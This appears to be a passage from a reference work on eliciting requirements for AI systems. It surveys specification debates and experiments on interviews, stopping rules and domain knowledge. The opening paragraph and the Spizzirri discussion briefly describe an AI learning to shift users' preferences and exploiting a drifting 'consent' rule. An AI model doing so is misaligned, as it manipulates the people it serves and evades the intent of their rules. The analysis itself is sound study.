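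An AI trained as if people's preferences were fixed may learn to influence them, which is worse than misjudging them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses common training practices and finds that they can reward a system for shifting people's preferences or locking them in place. An AI could score well at satisfying the clinic owner by teaching her to want the reminders that are easiest for it to send.

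Further questions don't solve this, because a person may have no settled preference between two actions. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being asked, suggests that an assistant should be able to recognise such cases and stop collecting data. In the worked example, that would mean noticing that p doesn't refer to anything. The assistant can then help by showing her what each choice leads to and letting her decide, perhaps starting with whichever is easier to undo.

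### The dispute over written specifications

The optimistic case for putting effort into stating goals, even those that cannot be fully stated, comes from engineering. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who treat the safety of superintelligence as a requirements problem, note that most AI systems are built without any requirements work. They want this work to begin before a superintelligence exists, and to cover both the system itself and the tasks people will later give it. They regard limits on what it can do, such as confinement and tripwires that shut it down, as ordinary constraints that current methods can handle.

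Beyond that, they are less confident. They have doubts about perfect specifications and malevolent systems, and they think that shaping what a superintelligence wants is beyond current requirements theory. Existing safety standards don't fill the gap, because they mostly deal with functions that fail, and a superintelligence could create hazards with every function working as designed. As a first step, they planned web questionnaires asking people from many walks of life what they want from a superintelligence. The replies would need careful handling, since people struggle to describe even how they tie their shoes.

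In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) accepts that every system runs on specifications and objects only to closed ones, which no longer change in response to what they govern. The argument has three parts. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single score can rank every outcome. And a capable AI changes the world its specification was written for. For example, a rule might require an assistant to get explicit consent before doing anything important. After months of friendly service, users may approve things they would once have refused, because they have come to trust the system. The assistant still obeys the rule, but "consent" now includes approvals that the rule's writers never considered.

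By this account, assistance games have the same problem. They assume that a person has a single consistent goal and represent doubt only about which goal it is.

Spizzirri thinks that updating the specification regularly, much as the parties in contract theory plan to renegotiate, is the right direction but falls short, because each retraining produces another fixed target that the system optimises against until the next one. A truly open specification would have to revise its own concepts through continuing contact with people. Nobody has shown how to build one, and Spizzirri admits that its values might drift or be manipulated, and that the monitoring needed to catch this would be another specification, which could also become closed. Spizzirri also accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision. Reminder software in a clinic is such a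 tool, and an annual review would probably be enough. An AI that handled all of the clinic's dealings with patients for years would be much closer to the case that worries Spizzirri.

Two people who work on AI safety have argued about this more bluntly. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that the field would succeed by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, which collects his remarks, includes his demand that finding hazards, ranking them and making that analysis readable become the norm. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. The case for this is strong, because people who didn't take part in a hazard analysis can criticise it once it is written down, and testers can check a system against a stated error tolerance.

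Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had spent years at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance parts and a sensor that had to work inside the sun's corona. He writes that those projects succeeded because the engineers knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered and understood it well enough to predict its performance before testing. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that founded and ran a company as Jeff Bezos did would be valuable because its owners couldn't say what it should be doing on a given day. In 1994, for example, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed.

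One could instead list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes argues that an AI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI that follows its spirit, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

The second half of that answer goes too far. It may hold for motivation, since making an AI care about the spirit of one rule is perhaps as hard as making it care about the spirit of 300. But a well-meaning AI also needs information. It can't learn from "Don't do bad things" whether this clinic would rather lose some appointments than risk exposing a diagnosis, but it could learn that from a longer document. Elicitation research is about this need for information, which Byrnes's argument doesn't remove.

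He also calls engineering practices the bare minimum for getting a new kind of system right the first time. He expects that the specification for an AGI would have to describe its motives or disposition more than its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write one.

Commenters raised practical objections. One observed that AI companies already write very long specifications for their chatbots, covering requests for medical advice or bioweapons, and that these specifications grow as the models improve. Another proposed making narrow components extremely reliable first. Byrnes compared this to certifying a car on a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour when people will drive it fast in cold rain. A third commenter pointed to methods for preventing industrial accidents, which specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that allow them, and leave the rest of the system's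 behaviour open.

That last suggestion fits the distinction between requirements and specifications. Byrnes's example shows that nobody could write the specification for an AI Bezos in advance, but the owner can still have requirements. She can want a profitable company that cheats nobody without knowing what cloud computing is, and she can state that requirement and leave the specification to the AI. But she then can't read the specification and judge whether it will give her what she asked for, and she will find it hard to name in advance the unwanted outcomes of a business she can't picture.

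## Experiments comparing ways of asking clients what they need

Work on assistance games can quantify the burden of asking a question, but it doesn't cover how to word one. Since the 1980s, other researchers have tested this by comparing ways of getting people to share what they know. Much of their work concerns interviews and three alternatives.

In an open interview, the analyst asks whatever seems useful and follows up the answers. In a structured interview, she asks questions prepared beforehand. In laddering, the analyst builds a tree from the client's answers. The clinic owner might divide missed appointments into forgotten and deliberate ones, then divide the forgotten ones into those booked months ahead and those moved at short notice. In card sorting, the owner would sort a stack of cards, perhaps one for each patient, into piles and explain what the cards in each pile have in common.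 In protocol analysis, she would go through tomorrow's appointments and describe her thinking as she decided whom to call.

In the experiments, card sorting and protocol analysis generally did worse than interviews, even though one might expect both to do well with knowledge that people can't easily describe. For example, how the owner sorts cards, or what she says while thinking aloud, might reveal her unspoken rule for which patients need a call.

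### Counting votes between experiments

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that interviews, preferably structured, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Intermediate representations, such as diagrams drawn during elicitation, brought no significant benefit. Davis and colleagues called these findings preliminary because researchers had generally not repeated the experiments.

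Dieste and Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) draws on largely the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. Their search found 564 publications, and they used 26, which contained 30 studies. These studies tested 43 techniques on 50 measures and gave 100 results, an average of two per measure. Dieste and Juristo combined the results into 17 findings.

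The usual way to combine experiments is meta-analysis, which averages the size of an effect across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos explain why they could not use it. Meta-analysis requires at least two runs of the same experiment, with the number of participants, the means and the variances from each. Researchers had usually changed the task, the participants or the setting between experiments, and they often left out the variances or even the means.

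The reviewers used something close to vote counting instead. For each claim, they listed the studies that supported it, contradicted it or found no difference. They replaced the names of the techniques with codes so that a reviewer who liked interviews couldn't unconsciously favour them.

Dieste and colleagues still had to decide which studies tested the same claim. One study compared the session lengths of interviews and laddering, and another compared those of "free elicitation" and "hierarchical dichotomization". Free elicitation is the marketing researchers' name for an interview, and hierarchical dichotomization is laddering in which every branch splits in two. Dieste and colleagues decided that the two comparisons were similar enough to count together. That gave them four studies of session length, of which two found no difference and two found differences in opposite directions. In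 their table, they mark the earlier finding of equal session lengths as no longer valid, but they still rely on it in their discussion.

Counting votes can suggest which of two techniques does better, but not by how much, and it gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one. A vote for "no difference" is especially hard to interpret, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. In this case, the people questioned in one study that repeatedly found no difference had little experience of the subject, while those questioned in the other studies had a lot.

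Most of the findings in the update rest on two or three studies, and few of those involved software clients. Only three of the nine useful publications that Dieste and colleagues added affected the results. Those three came from a journal on wood products, a marketing journal and a conference on artificial intelligence.

Within those limits, interviews did well in most comparisons, and structured interviews did better than open ones. The main exception is laddering, which Dieste and colleagues rate as almost as good as interviews, though harder to apply. They also note that laddering and card sorting can be more efficient in some cases. Jan (2016), in *Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation*, reports another exception from Dieste and Juristo's review, which is that techniques that build hierarchies brought out more information than open interviews.

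Card sorting and thinking aloud may have scored poorly partly because of how the experiments measured success. If an experiment counts pieces of information, a card sort that reveals the owner's one unspoken rule about phone calls will score lower than an interview that yields ten facts she could have put in an email. The reviews therefore don't establish which technique is best for tacit knowledge. They also don't establish how much the ranking depends on the situation. Carrizo Moreno, in *Empirical evidence of the influence of contextual attributes*, found that almost half of the circumstances thought to affect elicitation had never been tested.

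### Specific and general questions

A structured interview can help because its questions are well worded or because whoever wrote them knew the subject. In 1990, Agarwal and Tanniru had 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners elicit the rules and criteria behind capital budgeting, which is how a firm chooses its investments. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. In open interviews, the practitioners did slightly better than the students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Students who used a structured interview did significantly better than either group in the open interviews.

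However, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) point out in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* that the structured interview was based on a model of business decision-making. The students used domain knowledge that someone else had built into their questions, so the experiment can't separate the value of the structure from the value of that knowledge.

Questions that would suit any project allow a cleaner test of wording. In *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, Rogich and Browne (1998) randomly assigned 45 adults to three kinds of interview, in which they played the client for an online grocery shop, then a rarity. One group answered questions beginning with who, what, when, where, how and why. Another answered "semantic" questions, based on a theory of how knowledge is organised. The third answered "task characteristics" questions,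 which Rogich and Browne had written themselves. Some of these asked directly about goals, processes, tasks and data. Others were meant to counter overconfidence and the habit of mentioning whatever comes to mind most easily, for example by getting people to imagine a situation or argue against what they had just said.

| Average per person | Who, what, when | Semantic | Task characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
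| Requirements mentioned | 30.8 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| Broad categories covered | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed categories covered | 3.1 | 6.2 | 19.3 |

All three groups got about the same number of prompts. Neither the interviewer nor the person who coded the answers knew the hypotheses, and the coder also didn't know who had been in which group. *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001), a later journal version, reported the same main result.

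The task characteristics questions produced more than twice as many requirements as the general questions, and the clearest gain was in detail. The differences in the number of broad categories were not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but with only 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of one or two categories. The groups tended to emphasise the same categories. Rogich and Browne's conclusion that using more than one set of questions would be redundant goes too far, because two clients can talk equally often about what a screen should display and want different things on it.

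The scoring may also have favoured their technique because, according to Jan, the main categories used to code the answers follow the same model of goals, processes, tasks and information as the questions.

Jan repeated the comparison in writing with 97 computer science students, who answered questions about an educational game. Those who got an expanded version of the task characteristics questions gave an average of 13.48 requirements about goals, compared with 2.27 for those who got the general questions. They also said more about tasks and information and covered more categories, but did not say significantly more about processes. The general questionnaire had fewer prompts, which weakens this evidence because some of the gain may have come from asking more. Still, half of the students who got the general questions complained that the questions were confusing, compared with 27% of the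 others.

One of Jan's prompts asked why customers would not want to use the system. If an analyst asked the clinic owner why a patient might not want a reminder, she might well think of privacy. She would be much less likely to think of it if the analyst asked, "Who uses the system?"

The best wording also depends on what the analyst wants to find out. Aranda and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilt in which questions about procedures drew out more procedural knowledge than ambiguous questions or questions about facts did. The advantage was smaller when the subject was mainly procedural, presumably because people then talk about procedures whatever they are asked.

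### When analysts stop asking

An analyst with good questions can still stop too early. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, tested the analysts instead of the clients. Their participants were working analysts with at least two years' experience, 54 in all, and each interviewed the same person about an online grocery shop. She or he answered from note cards prepared in advance, so any differences in the results came from the analysts. The analysts thought aloud as they worked and then filled in a short questionnaire, and from this Pitts and Browne worked out how each had decided to stop. They were looking for four rules:

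- **Mental list.** The analyst has a list of things to find out and stops when it is complete.
- **Stable picture.** She stops when new answers no longer change how she imagines the problem.
- **Small gains.** She stops when the latest answer adds too little to be worth the trouble.
- **Enough evidence.** She stops when she is sufficiently confident that she has what she needs.

All four stopping rules depend on what the analyst already has in mind. If her list doesn't mention replies to reminders, she can complete it without learning that patients send them. The rule about enough evidence resembles the calculation in assistance games. *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) reports that analysts who used certain rules gathered more requirements, and more complete ones, than other analysts.

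After the first interview, Pitts and Browne randomly assigned each analyst one of two sets of prompts and asked them to reconsider the task. One set consisted of the familiar who, what and when questions. The other consisted of instructions to ask about causes and analogies, build scenarios, request examples and look for counterarguments. Aranda and colleagues, summarising results that Pitts and Browne published in 2007, report that the second, more specific set increased the number and completeness of the requirements.

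Pitts and Browne reported in 1998, before they had finished analysing their data, that analysts stop asking questions too early. The later result supports them, because the professionals in the study decided for themselves that they had asked enough when there was still more to find out.

### What analysts notice and what they write down

Between 2007 and 2016, Aranda and colleagues ran 14 quasi-experiments (experiments without full random assignment) to study which requirements analysts miss, since counting requirements doesn't show this. The 134 participants were mostly master's students in Madrid, but included 21 researchers and practitioners at a conference. Most had 30 minutes for an open interview with someone playing the client, then 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned.

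The interviews were about either a battery recycling plant, which was unfamiliar to the participants, or a messaging application, which was familiar. The researchers had listed 51 concepts, activities and requirements for the plant and 54 for the application, and had trained the people playing the client to answer questions about them. The researchers then checked which of these items appeared in each report.

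The items that analysts reported formed clusters around a few central concepts. These are some of the results for the recycling plant:

| Item | Analysts who reported it, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Batteries | 85 |
| Machines | 84 |
| Separating the batteries | 81 |
| Recording the delivery note when batteries arrive | 24 |
| Sending the metals to the warehouse | 19 |
| Storing material in vats | 11 |
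| Mercury | 7 |
| Shutting down the distiller when its time is up | 1 |

Most analysts described the middle of the process, where machines separate, crush and distil, but not how the batteries arrived or where the products went. For the messaging application, all 36 analysts mentioned messages and 34 mentioned sending them, but only 20 mentioned receiving them. One analyst reported that a notification should make a sound. Experience made little difference to which items the analysts reported.

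Aranda and colleagues suggest that analysts start with the most important thing in a subject, move outwards through whatever is connected to it, and then have trouble jumping to parts with few links to what they have already found. This would help explain why specific prompts work, since a prepared question can move the conversation to a topic the last answer would not have led to. The researchers say this is only a hypothesis. They had no independent measure of importance and treated it as self-evident that batteries and messages are central.

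If they are right, an analyst at the clinic would learn a lot about the reminder itself and much less about replies, changed phone numbers and cancelled appointments. Several of the owner's unstated needs concern those things.

An item could be missing from a report because the analyst never asked about it, because the client didn't mention it, or because the analyst heard it and left it out. To separate these causes, Aranda and colleagues replaced the interview with a recording that described the whole subject in under seven minutes. Fourteen people heard about recycling and ten about messaging. They could pause and rewind for up to 20 minutes. They answered a questionnaire only after writing their reports, so that its questions couldn't remind them of things to include.

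| Average share of items identified | Report after an interview | Report after the recording | Questionnaire after the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 35% | 35% | 71% |
| Recycling | 42% | 56% | 67% |

For the messaging application, analysts who heard a full description wrote reports no more complete than those of analysts who conducted an interview. Yet the same analysts could answer questions about roughly 38 of the 54 items, though they had written down only about 19. For recycling, the figures were about 34 and 29. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the report is a bigger problem than the conversation, because analysts fail to write down much of what they have learned. These omissions are hard for a client to detect, because she remembers telling the analyst about the paper diary and may assume that it is in the specification.

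The messaging figure probably overstates the loss. Participants who use messaging applications every day can answer many questions about them without learning the answers from the recording. They may also have left things out of the report because any reader would know them, just as clients do. Few participants could have guessed how a recycling plant works, so the smaller gap for that topic is better evidence that people lose knowledge when they write it up.

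Both groups were also very small. With ten people, one person changes the result for any item by ten percentage points, and with fourteen, by about seven. The comparison between the report and the questionnaire at least involves the same people, but the one between the recording and the interviews involves different people in different years. The 14-point gain in the recycling reports could therefore partly reflect who was in the group.

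The questionnaire drew out what analysts knew but hadn't volunteered, as specific questions did with clients in the grocery experiments. A person typing an instruction to an AI is much like an analyst with a blank report. She will probably write about the reminder and leave out the paper diary, though she could immediately answer a question about the diary.

Nobody in these experiments used AI, so applying the results to it is an inference. The results suggest that giving users specific, structured prompts will bring out more of what they need than simply inviting them to say what they want, and that most of the gain will be in detail about subjects they have already raised.

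## Experiments on whether analysts who know the domain elicit more

Prepared questions work partly because someone who understood the subject wrote them. An analyst who understands the subject herself might not need them, but she might also be so confident in her general knowledge of clinics that she doesn't ask how the client's clinic works.

Researchers have argued that domain knowledge can both help and hurt elicitation. An analyst who knows the domain shares a vocabulary with the client and can skip elementary questions, which use up the interview and make the analyst look incompetent. But an analyst who has seen ten similar projects may fill in the client's answers from memory. Users surveyed by a researcher named McAllister complained that developers specified the system they pictured instead of the one the users had asked for. Daniel Berry, a software engineering researcher, noticed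 that he did unexpectedly well at writing specifications in fields he knew little about, and he recommends putting a "smart ignoramus" on every team. The idea goes back at least to a NATO conference in 1969.

Domain knowledge can help an analyst ask better questions about some things and, in the same interview, lead her to skip questions she thinks she can already answer. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare what the analyst asked, what the client said and what the analyst then wrote down. No experiment so far has compared all three.

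### Sharper questions, and questions nobody asked

The best evidence on the questions analysts ask comes from *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012). Hadar and colleagues studied final-year information systems students in two successive years. In class, 58 students took turns playing analyst and client. Later, teams of two or three interviewed real customers for whom they were building software. The researchers sorted the questions into general ones that would suit almost any system, such as "How many users are expected to use the system?", and specific ones, such as asking a librarian what happens when a reader returns a book late.

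| Average number of questions per interview | Analysts who knew the domain | Analysts who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, in class | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| General, in class | 8.75 | 9.43 |
| Specific, with real customers | 4.67 | 1.00 |
| General, with real customers | 6.44 | 8.33 |

Those who knew the domain asked a significantly larger number of specific questions in both settings (p = .029 in class and p = .010 with customers). The differences in the number of general questions were not significant. With real customers, the typical team that lacked domain knowledge asked no specific questions.

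Some of this gap may come from the topics rather than the students' knowledge. In the second year's class, everyone with domain knowledge asked about university registration and everyone without it asked about biomedical experiments, and it may be easier to think of particulars about registration. The study also had only 21 teams with real customers. Hadar and colleagues counted questions and collected opinions. They did not measure how complete the requirements were, although later papers credit the study with showing that domain knowledge makes them more complete.

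The students made 222 remarks about the advantages of domain knowledge and 17 about its disadvantages, and 15 of those 17 came from students who had the knowledge. One student who had the knowledge left out questions that seemed trivial and realised afterwards that "I have basically decided the answer for the customer." Students who lacked the knowledge rarely thought of this danger, presumably because they had never been in a position to make the mistake.

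Experienced analysts worried more about the danger of a fixed point of view. Hadar and colleagues interviewed five, with 8 to 16 years in the job, and all five raised it without prompting. One admitted to sometimes cutting customers off mid-sentence, then finding out they had meant something else. Another explanation was that a consultancy earns its fee fastest by copying its previous project. One of the five said skipping questions was not necessarily harmful, because a customer would mention anything important. The research on unstated needs gives good reason to doubt that customers would do so.

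### The same students on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2016) tested whether analysts learn more from clients when they know the subject. Fourteen master's students in Madrid took part in September 2012, before a course on requirements. Each had the usual 30 minutes to interview a client about the messaging application, which 11 of the 14 said they were familiar with, and then wrote a report. Three days later they did the same for the battery recycling plant, which was new to nearly all of them.

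In January, after the course, 13 of the students returned for a second round. The unfamiliar subject, share trading, came first and the familiar one, university enrolment, came second. The researchers had a list of 50 to 54 items for each subject, and a student's score was the percentage of those items that appeared in the report. Two men played the client. Client A spoke English with the international students, and client B spoke Spanish with the native speakers.

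| Average score | Client A, in English | Client B, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| September, first: messaging (familiar) | 28.0% | 47.9% |
| September, second: battery recycling (unfamiliar) | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| January, first: share trading (unfamiliar) | 40.0% | 62.3% |
| January, second: university enrolment (familiar) | 46.3% | 85.2% |

Neither round alone showed a significant effect of domain knowledge (p = .633 and p = .301). When Aranda and colleagues analysed both rounds together, knowing the domain added 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12.0 (p = .005). That is three or four more items on a list of about 50.

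The table shows where this figure comes from. In September, the familiar subject did 3.1 points better with client A and 3.1 points worse with client B, so on average knowledge made no difference. In January, the familiar subject was ahead by 6.3 points with one client and 22.9 with the other, an average of 14.6. The familiar subject had come first in September and second in January, so practice from the first interview would have worked against it in September and in its favour in January. If k is the gain from knowledge and r is the gain from practice, then

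k − r = 0 in September

k + r = 14.6 in January

and both k and r are 7.3. Aranda and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, but it also gave 7.3 for each.

This is a reasonable way to separate the two, but it assumes that practice helped as much before the course as after it, and that the four subjects were otherwise equally hard. Aranda and colleagues matched the subjects for size and tried to balance their complexity. But if the enrolment list was easier to uncover, that would explain some of the effect attributed to knowledge. The study could also have underestimated the effect of knowledge, because some of the messaging items, as the researchers later wrote, were obscure even to people who sent messages every day. The low p-value reflects how consistent the students were, but with only two subjects of each kind, we can't tell whether the result would hold for other subjects.

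A more basic problem is that the scoring gave students credit for any listed item in the report, whether the client had mentioned it or the student had guessed it, and didn't penalize wrong guesses. Anyone who has used a messaging application can write "users can delete messages" without asking. The experiment therefore rewarded the assumptions that the pessimists warn about when those assumptions were correct. Interviews on familiar subjects were also shorter, at about 24 minutes compared with 30. Aranda and colleagues point out that this is what one would expect if knowledgeable analysts infer some needs instead of asking the client, although such analysts may also just get through the material faster.

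The lists also left out non-functional requirements, which cover qualities such as security and speed. When a student asked about one, the client said it wasn't relevant and changed the subject. The experiment therefore gave no credit for some of the best questions a knowledgeable analyst could ask. At the clinic, one such question would have been who else might see a patient's phone.

### The person being interviewed

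Two other differences in the joint analysis were much larger than the effect of knowledge. Students scored 20.9 points higher after the course than before it, and those who interviewed client B scored 26.7 points higher than those who interviewed client A.

The first of these is a weak measure of the course's effect. Every student took the course, so there was no comparison group, and by January they had also practised in two earlier interviews and were working on new subjects. In a later analysis that drew on more groups of students, Aranda and colleagues estimated that six weeks of such a course added about 5 points.

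Aranda and colleagues describe the person interviewed as a key factor in elicitation. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it, because only two people played the client, and they worked in different languages with different students. Client A was using his second language, and so were all but one of the students who talked to him. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the client's effect from the language's. It also can't separate either from the effect of the students, who were assigned to a client according to the language they spoke. The Spanish speakers might have written fuller reports whoever they had interviewed.

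Each student interviewed clients about both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so differences in talent largely cancel out when measuring the effect of knowledge. But no student interviewed both clients, so the comparison between clients rests on two groups of at most seven students each. The later analysis put the difference between clients at 18 to 23 points, but it isn't an independent check, because it includes the September interviews and because client and language varied together in the later rounds too.

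A large gap remains between the two interview situations. The two researchers playing clients had studied the same lists and agreed to answer fully without volunteering extra details, yet the results of the students who interviewed them still differed widely. Real clients vary much more than two researchers following the same instructions, so an analyst's everyday familiarity with the subject is probably not the main factor in how an interview goes.

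### Years of experience

Earlier studies found little sign that experienced analysts find out more, though employers often treat experience as a stand-in for knowledge. In Pitts and Browne's study of when analysts stop asking, the 54 professionals' years of experience had almost no relationship with the number of requirements they gathered (r = .075). In an experiment by Marakas and Elam with 20 people, experienced analysts identified about 3% more requirements than novices, a difference that chance could easily explain.

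Aranda and colleagues looked for an effect of experience in 12 quasi-experiments, using the battery and messaging interviews they collected between 2007 and 2015. The 2023 journal version separates experience in interviewing, other requirements work, software development and professional work in general. Among the 69 analysts who interviewed about battery recycling, none of the four made a noticeable difference, and together they explained 2% of the variation in scores.

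The messaging problem yielded usable data on 29 analysts. Each year of interviewing experience was associated with a score 4.4 points higher (p = .080), and each year of general professional experience with a score 2.6 points lower (p = .077). Neither result meets the usual threshold of p = .05, and the four kinds of experience together were not significant either (p = .199). The researchers nevertheless call the effect of interviewing experience "clearly" positive and advise analysts to stay within one domain or related ones.

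These numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. Of the analysts in the messaging group who reported their interviewing experience, 24 had no more than a year of it, six had two to four years, and one had five or more. The gain of 4.4 points a year therefore depends on seven people at most. The researchers also tested eight relationships, four for each subject, so one p-value below .10 would be unsurprising even if experience had no effect. The negative trend for professional experience also fits poorly with the 2016 paper, in which students with longer careers gained slightly more from knowing the domain.

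A more useful pattern in the data may be that analysts with more years of requirements work seldom did very badly, even though their average was no better. Aranda and colleagues drew a line by hand under the lowest scores and compared it to a learning curve. If the pattern is real, experience makes a very bad interview less likely without making a very good one more likely. But there were few experienced analysts, and the worst score in a small group is usually less extreme than in a large one.

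In the same study, analysts identified about 27% of the items on average for both the familiar and the unfamiliar subject, after the researchers adjusted the scores for differences such as the client and the type of interview. This comparison included more people than the 2016 experiment but was less controlled, and it shows practically no advantage for the familiar subject. Together, the interview studies are consistent with a small benefit from everyday familiarity, but also with no benefit.

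### The ignorant member of the team

The evidence that not knowing the domain helps comes mainly from experiments in which people generated ideas instead of interviewing anyone. In one by Kristensson and colleagues, summarised by Aranda and colleagues, 47 people proposed new services for mobile phones: 12 professional developers, 16 computer science students and 19 students of subjects such as business. The last group, the "ordinary users", produced the most original and valuable ideas, while the developers and computer science students produced ideas that were easier to build.

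The ordinary users were ignorant only of the technology. They knew as much as anyone about being a customer with a phone, and the services were for customers. In the clinic example, they would be closer to the owner than to an analyst who had never been in a clinic. So although this result is often cited as evidence that domain knowledge restricts people, it is a better argument for asking clients to propose things than for hiring uninformed analysts.

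Niknafs and Berry tested Berry's idea more directly in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*. They asked teams of three to spend half an hour thinking up requirements for a word processor that handles text running in both directions, such as Hebrew with English terms in it. They chose this subject because people who read Hebrew, Arabic or Persian know its difficulties well, while few other software developers know anything about them. After a first experiment with 19 teams seemed to favour teams with a member who didn't know the domain, they recruited more teams to reach ten for each possible mix of members who knew the domain and members who didn't. The evaluators sorted the ideas without knowing which team had produced them.

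| Members who did not know the domain | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas (median) | 12 | 16 | 17 | 31.5 |
| Relevant ideas (median) | 7.25 | 8.25 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| Feasible ideas (median) | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Innovative ideas (median) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Software engineering students per team (average) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Aranda and colleagues give contradictory accounts of this enlarged sample. In a table of earlier research, they report that teams with at least one ignorant member did better than teams with none. In the text, they report that the mix had no significant effect and that mixed teams almost always came up with fewer ideas than the others.

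Part of the confusion comes from the choice of average. The median mixed team had more ideas than the median team whose members all knew the domain. But the knowledgeable teams had a higher mean, at 23.5 ideas, compared with 16.5 and 18.3 for the two kinds of mixed team. Their mean was so much higher than their median because a few of the knowledgeable teams were extraordinarily productive, one of them on every measure.

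The doctoral thesis behind the experiments, Niknafs's *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities* (2014), is more cautious than most of the summaries. Niknafs calls the results "not conclusive" but sees some support for mixed teams, and he reports significant effects of other factors, especially education. Researchers normally follow a significant overall test with comparisons between pairs of groups. The thesis includes such comparisons for the number of computer science, software engineering and graduate students in a team, and for experience, but not for the mix of knowledge and ignorance. This suggests that the mix had no significant effect by itself, which agrees with the text of the 2016 paper.

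Niknafs concludes that a team benefits from a member who is ignorant of the domain but has studied computer science or software engineering. The last row of the table shows that the teams in which nobody knew the domain consisted almost entirely of software engineering students, while the teams in which everybody knew it had hardly any and were mostly graduate students from other technical fields. Training in software could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of ignorance.

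A smaller study in a company is consistent with Berry's idea, but it involved only one brainstorming group. Four of the company's developers and four outsiders from a university produced similar numbers of ideas, but the outsiders were better at coming up with new ones. The developers' ideas stayed close to the products they already knew.

### Why interviews and brainstorming can disagree

The brainstorming and interview results look opposite because the experiments measured almost opposite things. In the Madrid interviews, analysts got credit only for requirements the researchers had already written down, so original ideas scored nothing. In the brainstorming sessions, evaluators counted an idea as innovative only if they knew of no existing product that had it. Familiarity with existing products helps an analyst recover a standard list of requirements but makes it harder to think of ideas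 that aren't on it.

Aranda and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a method that has worked before even when a better one is available. Hadar and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Wiley in which knowledge of a field led people to consider too narrow a range of solutions to puzzles. Warning them not to rely on what they knew didn't help. People with a little knowledge found the right answer more often than those with the most. However, the puzzles were designed to mislead experts, and most clients don't try to mislead analysts.

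In an interview, the client can also correct an analyst who has misunderstood the field, so her ignorance slows her down but need not leave a mistake in the specification. A brainstorming team has nobody to ask, but evaluators discard the irrelevant ideas afterwards, which may limit the harm. The teams in which nobody knew the domain had by far the most ideas, but about as many relevant ones as the other teams.

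The strongest part of Berry's argument is that an ignoramus may ask a naive question that exposes something all the experts had taken for granted, and neither kind of experiment tested this. The brainstorming teams had no client whose assumptions they could expose. The clients in Madrid had memorised a list, so they had little tacit knowledge of the subject for a naive question to bring out. Ferrari and colleagues came closer with their interviews, in which the analyst's confusion often brought out something the client had left unsaid, but they didn't compare that analyst with one who knew the field.

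### What this predicts for an AI that knows the field

Applying these results to AI requires a long extrapolation. "Knowing the domain" in Madrid meant having sent text messages or enrolled at a university. The clients had the complete list beforehand, so they always knew more about the subject than the analysts did. An AI that has learned most of what people have published about clinics, reminders and patient privacy is far outside that range, and it may know more than the client. The 7.3 points can't be scaled up to estimate how much that knowledge would help.

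The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to AI than the numbers are. An AI that knows clinics should ask the owner more specific questions than a newcomer would, but it will also have plausible answers to nearly all the questions it could ask her, and may guess instead of asking. For example, it could wrongly assume that her clinic has an electronic diary because most clinics do. Better general knowledge makes such guesses right more often, which gives the owner less reason to check them.

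Analysts' confidence that they know a subject is also a poor sign that they do. In Madrid, 10 of the 13 students said they were familiar with share trading. When the researchers questioned them individually, they all admitted that they did not really know the subject, and those who had claimed the most familiarity had written the least complete reports.

This reference's own inference is that more domain knowledge alone will modestly increase how much an AI learns about a particular client's needs, while raising the risk of unexamined assumptions. This prediction covers what only the client can supply, such as local facts and priorities, not the general expertise the AI already has. Evidence that more knowledgeable models learn far more of those facts and priorities without questioning people differently would count against it.

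## Field cases in which experts found unstated needs

The students who interviewed clients in Madrid could only talk to them. Analysts on real projects can also watch people work, show them a rough version of the system, or propose things nobody has asked for. The analyst then leads the search for requirements, and the client either reacts to what she presents or keeps working.

### Watching ship surveyors at work

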